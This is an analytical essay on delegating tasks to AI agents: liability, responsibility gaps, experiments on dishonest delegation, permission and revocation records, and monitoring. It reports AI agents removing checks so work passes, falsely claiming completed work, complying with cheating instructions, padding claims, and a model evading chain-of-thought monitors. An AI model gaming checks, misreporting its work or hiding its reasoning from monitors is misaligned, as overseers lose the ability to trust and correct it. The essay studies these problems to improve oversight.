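The doctrine fits programs badly because it makes one party liable for another's wrong, and if programs are not legal persons, Z cannot commit a legal wrong. Courts can instead hold the firm directly liable. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada liable for misleading advice about bereavement fares that its website chatbot had given a passenger. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the advice accurate, and the tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

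Mara's client may not need to show that anyone was careless. If the firm is allowed to charge only what the trip cost, it will normally have to refund the 300 euros. The firm can probably ask Mara for the same sum, since it overpaid her by that much, and she would then have to return the money even though she did nothing wrong.

The law also imputes knowledge, meaning it treats a principal as knowing whatever an agent knows that matters to the agent's work. If the assistant knew that the room cost 180 euros, the firm generally cannot defend itself by saying that no manager knew. Without this rule, firms could gain by keeping their decision-makers ignorant. Exceptions include cases where the agent was acting against the principal's interests.

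Imputed knowledge affects the firm's legal position, but it cannot show that Mara is to blame, because what her assistant knew does not change what she believed when she submitted the form. It is also unclear whether the rule could apply to Z. If Z logged that the receipt was unreadable and nobody opened the log, a court would have to decide whether that counts as the firm knowing. The court might instead ask whether a careful firm would have checked the log.

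In criminal law, the doctrine of innocent agency lets a court convict someone of a crime that another person physically carried out. It applies when the other person is innocent, for example because he is a small child or doesn't know the relevant facts. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave laudanum to a nurse and told her it was medicine. The nurse put it aside, but her five-year-old son gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder.

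She had tried to delegate the dose to the nurse, who never gave it, and she had not asked the boy to do anything. None of the repaired accounts implies that she delegated anything to him, so a person can be guilty of what an innocent agent does without having delegated it to that agent. If Mara told P to invent a hotel bill so that she could cheat the client, a court could treat P as a mere tool and convict her because of what she intended and caused, without deciding whether P was a delegatee.

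Sometimes what one agent does also counts as an act of another. When a spokesperson reads out a statement, the company has made an announcement, even if none of its directors is aware of it at the time. Philosophers call this proxy agency. It depends on a rule or shared understanding that gives the spokesperson's words this status, so it fits the public-act account well.

Proxy agency works best for acts that such rules define. If a program sends the client an invoice in the usual way, Mara's firm has billed the client. But lying requires a state of mind, so the firm has not lied merely because the invoice contains Z's invented figure. The maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself is therefore plausible for billing but not for lying.

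### The responsibility gap

If Mara took reasonable care, the engineers tested Z properly, and programs cannot be to blame, then nobody may be to blame for the false bill. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the name "responsibility gap" to a situation of this kind. *The Start Button Problem* quotes his explanation that our usual ways of assigning responsibility conflict with our sense of justice because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions". His argument, which concerned machines that learn, can be set out as follows:

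1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things that learning machines do, because their makers and users cannot fully predict what the machines will learn.
3. The machines are not responsible for these things themselves.
4. So nobody is responsible for them.
5. But justice sometimes requires that somebody be responsible for them.

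"Responsible" has to mean "to blame" here. If it meant task responsibility or liability, the conclusion would be false, because P still owes Mara an accurate report and the firm still owes the client a refund. *The Start Button Problem* likewise notes that legal remedies, such as product liability or legal personhood for AI systems, often rest on convention and leave the moral question open. The paper also describes how much philosophers disagree about the gap. Robert Sparrow and Mark Coeckelbergh, among others, think it exists, Sven Nyholm thinks it exists but can be closed, and Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs deny it does.

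One reply is that control over the choice to delegate can be enough for responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we blame him because he could have decided not to drive. Similarly, Mara could not control what Z did with the smudged receipt, but she could decide whether to use P and whether to check the report. If she knew that P often got amounts wrong, she is to blame for relying on it.

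This reply works only when the choice was a bad one. Suppose P makes a serious mistake in one report out of a hundred, and Mara in three. Using P made the client less likely to overpay, so it would be strange to blame Mara for using it. Here it is better to reject the fifth premise and call the false bill an accident. This is easy to accept when the client loses 300 euros and gets them back, but harder when a machine kills someone. Still, we already accept that some deaths from properly tested medicines are nobody's fault.

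*The Start Button Problem* traces responsibility to the person who starts the machine. In its imaginary car factory, whoever presses the button is responsible for the cars the factory produces in the normal way. But the paper concedes that it may be too much to hold her entirely responsible if the robots unexpectedly change the design, because she could neither foresee nor control the change. Pressing the button makes her a cause of the altered car but doesn't show that she is to blame for it. In Mara's chain, it is also unclear whether the button press is Mara's request, the firm's decision to install P, or the engineers' launch of Z.

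Another reply is that an organisation is responsible. DeBardeleben (2026) argues this about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and no person had directed them individually. But OpenAI had instructed the system to attempt advanced attacks, had made it less likely to refuse them, and had relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben concludes that people who say the system went rogue are looking for accountability in the wrong place.

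That seems right but incomplete. A person in control of these decisions could have made them differently, but an organisation can also reach a bad decision through many people who each act reasonably on what they know. We could then blame the organisation itself, even though none of its members is to blame. Some dispute that an organisation can be to blame in this way. For them, the same gap appears inside the organisation, because nobody is to blame for the decision, but they can still hold the organisation liable.

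### Delegatees with nothing to lose

A human delegatee who performs badly may lose a job, a licence or their reputation. DeBardeleben argues that the prospect of such losses affects how people act before anything goes wrong, and that AI systems face no such prospect. He calls this difference accountability asymmetry. Engineers can retrain a model, restrict its tools or shut it down, but these measures don't give the model a personal stake in what it does next. When it acts badly, the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it.

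His main example is an AI agent that has to fix a failed physics simulation. It could get the program to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the check that revealed the problem. Either would complete the assigned task while hiding evidence that the scientists need. A human scientist who did this knowingly would risk her career. The agent might predict the harm equally well, but it would not face that risk because it has no career.

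One objection is that we hold the manufacturer and the airline responsible for a plane's autopilot, and don't expect the autopilot to worry about losing its job. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but replies that a firm's liability affects the agent only indirectly, through the firm's precautions. If the firm has taken none, the prospect of paying damages later does not stop the agent from removing the check now.

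One could try to remove the asymmetry by giving AI systems something to lose. DeBardeleben doubts that this would make them safer, because a system that wanted to keep its position might hide its mistakes or resist being shut down. People who fear losing their jobs also hide mistakes, but the problem would be worse if an AI system were better at hiding them.

The asymmetry does not rule out delegation from P to W, because none of the accounts requires a delegatee to have anything to lose. An employee who has already resigned can still receive a task. The asymmetry does affect whether P can rely on W. If W has nothing to lose by defaulting, P has to rely more on W's record and on any limits the firm has placed on W.

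### Delegators who do not say what they want

A delegator can benefit from a vague request because the delegatee may do something the delegator would not have done herself, and other people may blame her less for it. Experiments have found both effects.

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three laboratory experiments in which some participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. A later paper, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, explains that participants tended to choose the agents who would give least. Participants therefore did not need to tell an agent to be selfish.

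Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how far delegating protects the delegator from punishment. They put students into groups of four with 20 points to divide. The first player could choose a fair division, 5 points each, or an unfair one, 9 each for the first and second players and 1 each for the other two. The first player could also hand the decision to the second, who then had to make it. One of the other two could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group.

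First players who chose the unfair division themselves received an average punishment of 4.27 points. When they handed over the decision and the second player chose unfairly, they received 1.31 points and the second player received 3.96. People seem to have delegated partly for this reason. When nobody could punish, 17 per cent of first players handed over the decision, but when punishment was possible, 56 per cent did. With punishment possible, first players who delegated earned more on average than those who chose either division themselves.

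In a separate version, first players could leave the decision to a computerised die with a 40 per cent chance of producing the unfair division. When it did, their punishment was 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing unfairly themselves. Using the die therefore reduced the punishment by about a third, whereas delegating to a person had reduced it by about two thirds. The experiment does not show whether people treat a delegator who uses a program like P more like one who uses a die or one who uses a person, because the die had no options to weigh.

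Bartling and Fischbacher also tested what best predicts punishment. Their measure of responsibility depends on how much each player's choice raised the probability of the unfair division. In a separate session, people guessed on average that 49 per cent of first players would delegate, that 38 per cent of the rest would be unfair, and that 34 per cent of second players would be unfair if they had to decide. On these figures, the probability of an unfair division is

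0.51 × 0.38 + 0.49 × 0.34 ≈ 0.36

before anyone moves. If the first player delegates, it falls to 0.34. Because delegating has not raised it, the measure assigns the first player no responsibility, and all of it goes to the second player if she chooses unfairly. This is the same reasoning that seemed to excuse Mara for using a program that makes fewer mistakes than she does.

The measure explained 42 per cent of the variation in punishment, compared with 29 per cent for a measure of how unkind each player's action was expected to be. This does not establish a behavioural account, because the second measure did not directly capture what the players wanted. Punishment is also an imperfect guide to blame. Delegators received 0.24 points of punishment when the second player was fair and 1.31 when the second player was unfair, although delegators had done the same thing in both cases. Second players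 received 0.75 points when the first player had chosen the unfair division, although second players had then done nothing. *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013) found that delegators could shift punishment onto someone who could choose only between two unfair divisions and so seems not to have deserved it.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied delegation to machines. In their first study, 597 people saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others gave instructions to a simple program in one of these ways:

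- They stated what number it should report for each possible roll.
- They chose one of three sets of example reports to train it on. One set was honest, one was partly dishonest, and one always reported a six.
- They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95 per cent of the people who reported for themselves were honest. The share was about 75 per cent among those who had to state exact rules, 50 per cent among those who chose examples, and 15 per cent among those who set a goal. In a second study with 801 people, delegation was optional, and the results for those who chose to delegate were very similar.

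Setting the dial is a form of open delegation, since the program has to work out which numbers to report. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people cheat more this way because they don't have to spell out the lie. The pattern fits that explanation, but their questions about participants' moral emotions produced no clear result. Vagueness cannot be the whole explanation, because people who had to write exact rules were still less honest than those who reported for themselves.

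The 15 per cent figure also needs careful interpretation, because only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, and someone who nudged the dial slightly towards profit counted as partly cheating. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, so the categories do not explain the effect. The percentages are still not a precise comparison of how many people in each group wanted to cheat.

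In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They were not significantly more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask people. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 79 per cent. About half of the human agents refused, although they would have earned more by complying. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instructions was the most effective way to reduce the models' compliance. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

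In a further study, participants had to declare earnings on which they owed a 35 per cent tax to the Red Cross. They told machine agents to declare 82.9 per cent of their income, slightly less than the 85.0 per cent they told human agents to declare. Machines again complied with requests for full cheating more often than people did, though less often than they had with the die rolls.

The human agents' refusals complicate DeBardeleben's argument. These agents were anonymous workers on a website who lost money by refusing, so fear for their careers is an unlikely explanation. More likely, many did not want to cheat. Human delegatees therefore differ from these models partly because they have scruples, and an organisation that replaced its staff with such models would lose a check that does not depend on the threat of punishment. Better training might restore some of that check.

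Delegating can also have good effects. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation led to more public-spirited behaviour in a game where a group risks a shared loss unless its members contribute enough. The effect seems to depend on what people delegate and what their delegatees are likely to do with it, as well as on whether they delegate.

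These studies give good evidence that people can benefit from leaving their intentions unstated, and that others often let them. They give much less evidence about how to define delegation, because in each experiment the researchers decided in advance which choices would count as delegating. None of the accounts disputes that the participants handed over a decision or a report, but they differ on whether someone who turned the dial to "maximize profit" also delegated the lying. On the mental-state account, she did if she wanted false reports and set the dial to get them. On the behavioural account, it depends on whether setting a goal that the program can reach only by misreporting counts as specifying misreporting. On a public-act account, it depends on what the setting means under the rules of the experiment. The number of people who chose the setting doesn't show which of these answers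 is right.

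## Monitoring and controlling delegated action

Scrupulous staff do some of an employer's checking, because they refuse bad instructions. A firm that delegates to programs may have to arrange more of the checking itself. Its overseers need to look at different things depending on what they want to establish.

On the behavioural account, an overseer needs the messages and the results to show that P delegated the report to W. On the public-act account, she also needs to know which permissions and commitments were in force. If P's authority ended on Friday, the message "submit the claim" may be a valid assignment on Thursday but not on Saturday. On the mental-state account, she needs evidence of what P wanted and why it sent the message. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish black-box monitoring, which covers only a system's inputs and outputs, from white-box monitoring, which gives access to its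 internal states and reasoning. White-box access helps with the mental-state account, but the overseer still has to work out which of P's internal states, if any, are intentions.

Overseers have other reasons to look at all three kinds of evidence. Someone who thinks delegation is purely a public act may still want to know whether P is trying to cheat the firm, just as a bank may want to know a borrower's plans even though a loan is only a contract.

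### Who checks the work

Falcone and Castelfranchi treat checking as an action in its own right, aimed at finding out whether another action has succeeded. A delegator can therefore allocate the checking separately from the task, and has four options:

- The delegatee checks its own work.
- A third agent checks it.
- Nobody checks it.
- The delegator keeps the checking.

The delegator need not announce the choice, since it may be implicit in the agents' roles or in how they have worked together before.

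If W checks its own form, the check takes little effort and W has all the materials, but its report of the check is only as reliable as W. *Babysitting AI Agents* identified 6,623 failures in users' posts, about a tenth of which involved an agent claiming to have done something it had not. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all. These posts are complaints, so they don't show how often agents misreport their work, but they do show that the problem occurs in ordinary use.

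The firm could instead have another worker, V, reread the receipts. This is a second delegation, so someone has to decide who checks V, and the firm must eventually trust a check without verifying it. V is also a poor check on W if both run on the same model, because they may misread a smudge in the same way.

Long chains make third-party checking harder, since P may have no contract with Z and no access to its work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that W monitor Z, sign a summary of Z's performance and pass it up to P. P then has to check how well W monitors Z, perhaps by relying on an outside body that certifies W's methods. In the case of the smudged receipt, W might honestly sign a statement that Z had read every receipt, because Z had returned a number for each. The signature would prove that the statement came from W and that nobody had altered it, but not that the figure of 480 euros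 was correct.

Leaving work unchecked is sensible when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. Mara can let P draft a claim unsupervised if she will read the draft, but the effects of submitting it are harder to reverse.

If Mara does all the checking herself, she may save no time. One user in *Babysitting AI Agents* supervised an agent so closely that the job took several times longer than doing it alone. In the same study, 73 experienced users rated written scenarios, and the failures they rated as most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions, not a test of what people notice, but if they are accurate, a delegator who relies on her own quick look at the result will tend to miss the most severe failures.

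### Help beyond the instruction

Checking is simplest when the delegatee was supposed to do exactly what the delegator asked. It is harder at Falcone and Castelfranchi's higher levels of help. Suppose Mara asks P to book her on the 8.15 train to Lyon, where she is meeting a client at noon. P could help at any of five levels:

| Level of help | What P does | What an overseer must know to judge it |
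|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Books the 8.15 | What Mara asked for |
| Overhelp | Books the 8.15 and a hotel room | Whether she plans to stay the night |
| Critical help | Finds the train full and books a coach that arrives in time | Whether she cares how she gets there |
| Critical overhelp | Books the coach and a hotel room | Whether she cares how she gets there, and whether she plans to stay |
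| Hyper-critical help | Arranges a video call instead, because her doctor has emailed her advice not to travel | Whether she would put her health before meeting in person |

An overseer can judge literal help by comparing the request with the booking. To judge critical help, she needs to know the result Mara wanted as well as the action Mara named. If Mara had included that result in her request, a record of the request would be enough.

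This remedy fails for hyper-critical help, which serves interests that the delegator did not take into account. Mara wasn't thinking about her health when she asked for a seat on the train, so no record of the request would mention it. The overseer has to ask her, or form a view of what matters to her. Without such a view, hyper-critical help looks like disobedience, since Mara did not get the seat she asked for.

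The overseer may also need to know why P arranged the video call. If P would have arranged it even without the doctor's email, perhaps because calls are easier to book, P did not do it for the sake of Mara's health.

Public rules can make some of this unnecessary. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that a delegatee is entitled to take an initiative when both agents know that the delegator is committed not to oppose it or be surprised by it. Mara's firm could announce that P may change a means of transport but may not cancel a trip. If P cancelled one, an overseer could then conclude that P had overstepped without deciding whether the cancellation was good for Mara. The overseer would still have to know what Mara wanted in order to decide whether the rule was sensible.

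*Babysitting AI Agents* describes research by Pochampally and colleagues, who found that users often regretted delegating when an agent exceeded the authority they meant to give it, even if they rated the result as successful.

### Records of permission

Rules about what a delegatee may do are more useful if other people's software can check them. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) say a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a particular person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. Their proposed credential identifies the agent and the user, lists the permissions and their limits, and carries a digital signature that links it to the user.

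A limit in a credential has an advantage over a limit in an instruction because it does not depend on what the agent believes or intends. Suppose Mara gives an agent, P, her card number and tells it to spend no more than 300 euros on a flight. P might overspend because it misunderstands her or because a dishonest website tricks it. If the booking service instead stores the card and enforces the limit, P cannot spend more than 300 euros there.

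Credentials can also show a service what an agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a text-only agent to suggest diagnoses. The patient portal treats the agent as the doctor and sends it a specialist's video, which it cannot process. The agent adds a standard warning that it has not used all the information, but the doctor overlooks it. If a credential had stated the limitation, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

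Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, give an exact form for such records. A delegation has five parts: the person u who issues it, the agent x who receives it, the permission p, a start time and an end time. A separate record shows that u owns x. The agent may use the permission at time t if and only if

Own(u, x) ∧ Del(u, x, p, start, end) ∧ start ≤ t ≤ end ∧ ¬Revoked(u, x, p, t)

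In words, u owns the agent, u has given it this permission, the permission is current, and u has not revoked it.

In one example, Alice lets a trading program make trades of up to 50,000 dollars for 30 days. Halfway through, the program starts responding unusually slowly, which may mean that someone has tampered with it. Alice revokes the permission one minute after the program submits a trade for the full 50,000 dollars. The system makes any trade above 10,000 dollars wait about 13 minutes, and a revocation takes about four minutes to become final. Her revocation is therefore final about five minutes after the program submitted the trade, and the system rejects the trade.

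On these figures, she has roughly nine minutes to revoke. If she notices the problem after ten, she may be too late. A right to revoke is therefore of little use unless somebody is watching, and the waiting period should depend on how quickly that person can respond.

The formula also doesn't track total spending. If "up to 50,000 dollars" applies to each trade, ten 50,000-dollar trades in a day would all pass. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) limits total spending as well as single transactions. Before an agent acts, the protocol reserves the amount from the agent's remaining allowance and then issues a single-use credential.

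Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their records establish who is responsible for an agent but cannot force that person to pay, except from money already set aside. Any record of delegation has this limit, because collecting a debt requires a court or a similar body.

Revoking a permission also differs from shutting an agent down. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* points out that these powers may belong to different parties. When a vendor runs an agent for a customer, for example, the customer can revoke the agent's authority to act for her, while the vendor can shut it down.

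### Passing permissions down the chain

The records that Ramil and colleagues describe always have a human issuer, so P could not use one to give W access to Mara's receipts. Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule for chains, which they call privilege attenuation. An agent that subdelegates should pass on only those of its own permissions that the subtask requires. For the expenses report, the records might be:

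| Issuer | Receiver | Permission | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | P | Read the March receipts and card statement, and submit one claim of up to 1,000 euros | Friday |
| P | W | Read the March receipts and card statement | Thursday |
| W | Z | Read the March receipts | Wednesday |

Let G(x) be the set of permissions that agent x receives through this chain. The rule guarantees that

G(Z) ⊆ G(W) ⊆ G(P)

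where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. If someone tricks Z into requesting the card statement, the system that stores it will reject the request. W cannot let Z submit a claim either, because W has no permission to submit one itself.

To apply the rule, the system has to check the whole chain whenever an agent uses a permission. Z's access depends on W's record, which depends on P's. If Mara revokes P's access to the receipts on Tuesday, Z's access should end too. So Tomašev and colleagues want revocation to take effect along the entire chain. Switching P off might not be enough, because the records P and W issued could remain valid until they expire.

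An agent may hold a permission without having the right to pass it on, as van der Hoek and colleagues also suggested. Tomašev and colleagues separate the two because an agent may be competent to do a job but a poor judge of who else can be trusted with it.

Limiting each delegate to a subset of the delegator's permissions does not keep total spending within a budget. Suppose P may spend 1,000 euros and gives W and V permission to spend up to 1,000 each. Neither has received more than P held, but together they can spend 2,000. Two agents can share permission to read a receipt because reading does not use it up, but a budget has to be divided between them. The reservations in *Provable Authority* would prevent the overspending if W and V had to draw on the same allowance.

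### Within permission but against the purpose

Even a perfect system of permissions can still allow delegated action that the delegator did not want. Suppose Mara had 640 euros of work expenses in March. She also stayed in the hotel for two extra nights as a private holiday. These nights cost 300 euros, which she meant to pay herself, but the hotel put all the nights on one bill. Z reads the bill correctly, W enters the full amount, and P submits a claim for 940 euros.

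Every check passes. P is acting for Mara, its permission is current, it has submitted only one claim, and the amount is below 1,000 euros. W and Z have read only what they were allowed to read. But the claim includes the cost of Mara's holiday, and she wanted her firm to repay only what she had spent on work.

Mara could have set the limit at 640 euros, but she would first have had to add up the receipts, which was part of the job she was delegating. She could have limited the claim to "business costs", but software would then have to decide which nights were for business, which the bill does not show. South and colleagues propose translating permissions from ordinary language into rules that software can enforce. This would work well for "hotels only" or "nothing after Friday", but it can't supply a fact about Mara's plans that she never mentioned.

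The difficulty affects open delegation generally. A delegator who leaves a task open has to permit a range of actions, some of which will turn out to be wrong. If she permitted only the right action, the task would no longer be open.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a related danger in long chains. People who accept an authority have a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they follow without thinking, and current AI systems behave similarly when a request does not trigger a safety rule. W enters the hotel bill because P asked for hotel costs, and P passes on the total because W supplied it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask when a permitted request is ambiguous. One question to Mara about the extra nights would have been enough here. But an agent that asks about everything is hardly worth delegating to, and some complaints in *Babysitting AI Agents* are about agents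 that asked too many questions.

In this version, P was only careless. Another P might have noticed that the extra nights were private and included them to make the claim bigger. The permission records and the claim would be identical in both cases. The firm would still want to know which P it had, because a P that pads claims on purpose is likely to find other ways to do it.

### Relying on a detector of intentions

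Suppose the firm buys a detector that estimates the aim behind each assignment its agents make. The agents make 10,000 assignments a month, and 20 of them have a forbidden aim, such as padding a claim. The detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. These numbers are invented, but they show what happens when the thing one is looking for is rare:

- Forbidden assignments flagged: 0.90 × 20 = 18
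- Innocent assignments flagged: 0.05 × 9,980 = 499
- Share of flags that are right: 18 ÷ (18 + 499) = 18 ÷ 517 ≈ 3.5 per cent

The detector also misses two forbidden assignments. It classifies about 95 per cent of all assignments correctly, but a firm that shut down an agent at every flag would be wrong more than 96 per cent of the time. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only 18 of the 9,980 innocent assignments, or about 0.18 per cent.

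The flags are still useful for deciding which assignments to review. On average, a reviewer would find a forbidden aim in about one of every 29 flagged assignments, compared with one of every 500 chosen at random. But because most flagged assignments have no forbidden aim, a flag alone is a bad reason for a penalty.

A second check would make the flags more accurate. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and its errors were independent, both checks would flag about 16 of the 18 forbidden assignments and about 25 innocent ones, so roughly 39 per cent of those flags would be right. But two detectors that read the same text are likely to make the same mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence.

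Permissions do not depend on these estimates. If P may not submit a claim above 1,000 euros, the firm's software can reject a larger one without any information about why P sent it. A firm that relied only on inferred intentions would lose this protection and have to act on flags that are mostly wrong.

### Written reasoning as evidence of aims

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text seems an obvious place to look for intentions. If P writes that it will include the private nights because a larger claim is better, an overseer has much stronger evidence of P's intention than the claim alone provides.

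*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning of open-weight models with their final answers. The researchers gave the models misleading hints and looked for acknowledgements that a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4 per cent of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged this influence, the answer did not, so someone reading only the answers would have missed it. In 11.8 per cent of all the cases where a hint had an influence, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

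This is good evidence that reading the reasoning helps but is not enough. The study is less informative about intentions, because a hint can influence a model's answer without the model aiming at anything forbidden. Similarly, a person may not realise that a misleading remark has swayed her, in which case she would not be concealing it by failing to mention it.

Whether reasoning is faithful is also a different question from whether it is monitorable, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) calls for separate evidence for each. Roughly, reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and monitorable if an overseer can use it to detect misbehaviour. P's reasoning might be a poor explanation of how it calculated the total, leaving out most of the steps, but still be good enough for the overseer because it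 reveals that P meant to pad the claim.

Models can become harder to monitor as they improve in other ways. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests of this kind, so they mainly show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. However, the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's fuller report on the model, in which monitorability also decreased in the company's standard evaluations.

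OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor, meaning roughly that it is better at staying within its authority and respecting safety limits. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This decrease is hard to interpret on its own because monitorability has also fallen. If the flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of the decrease could come from reasoning that reveals less. OpenAI has other evidence of better alignment, including tests of whether the model respects security restrictions, so uncertainty about this figure is not a reason to dismiss the claim.

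The company treats alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It also concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. That seems right, especially since developers might build future models that write down less of it. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. They feared that its design would encourage other companies to go further, until people could no longer read models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

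The counterfactual test of intention does not depend on written reasoning. If an engineer suspects that P made a flagged assignment to get Mara's card statement, she can put the statement in P's folder beforehand and check whether P still makes the assignment. Testing all 10,000 assignments this way would be expensive, but the firm might manage the 517 flagged ones. The engineer would still have to find out what P intended to use the statement for, since P might also skip the assignment if it were honestly compiling the report and already had the statement.
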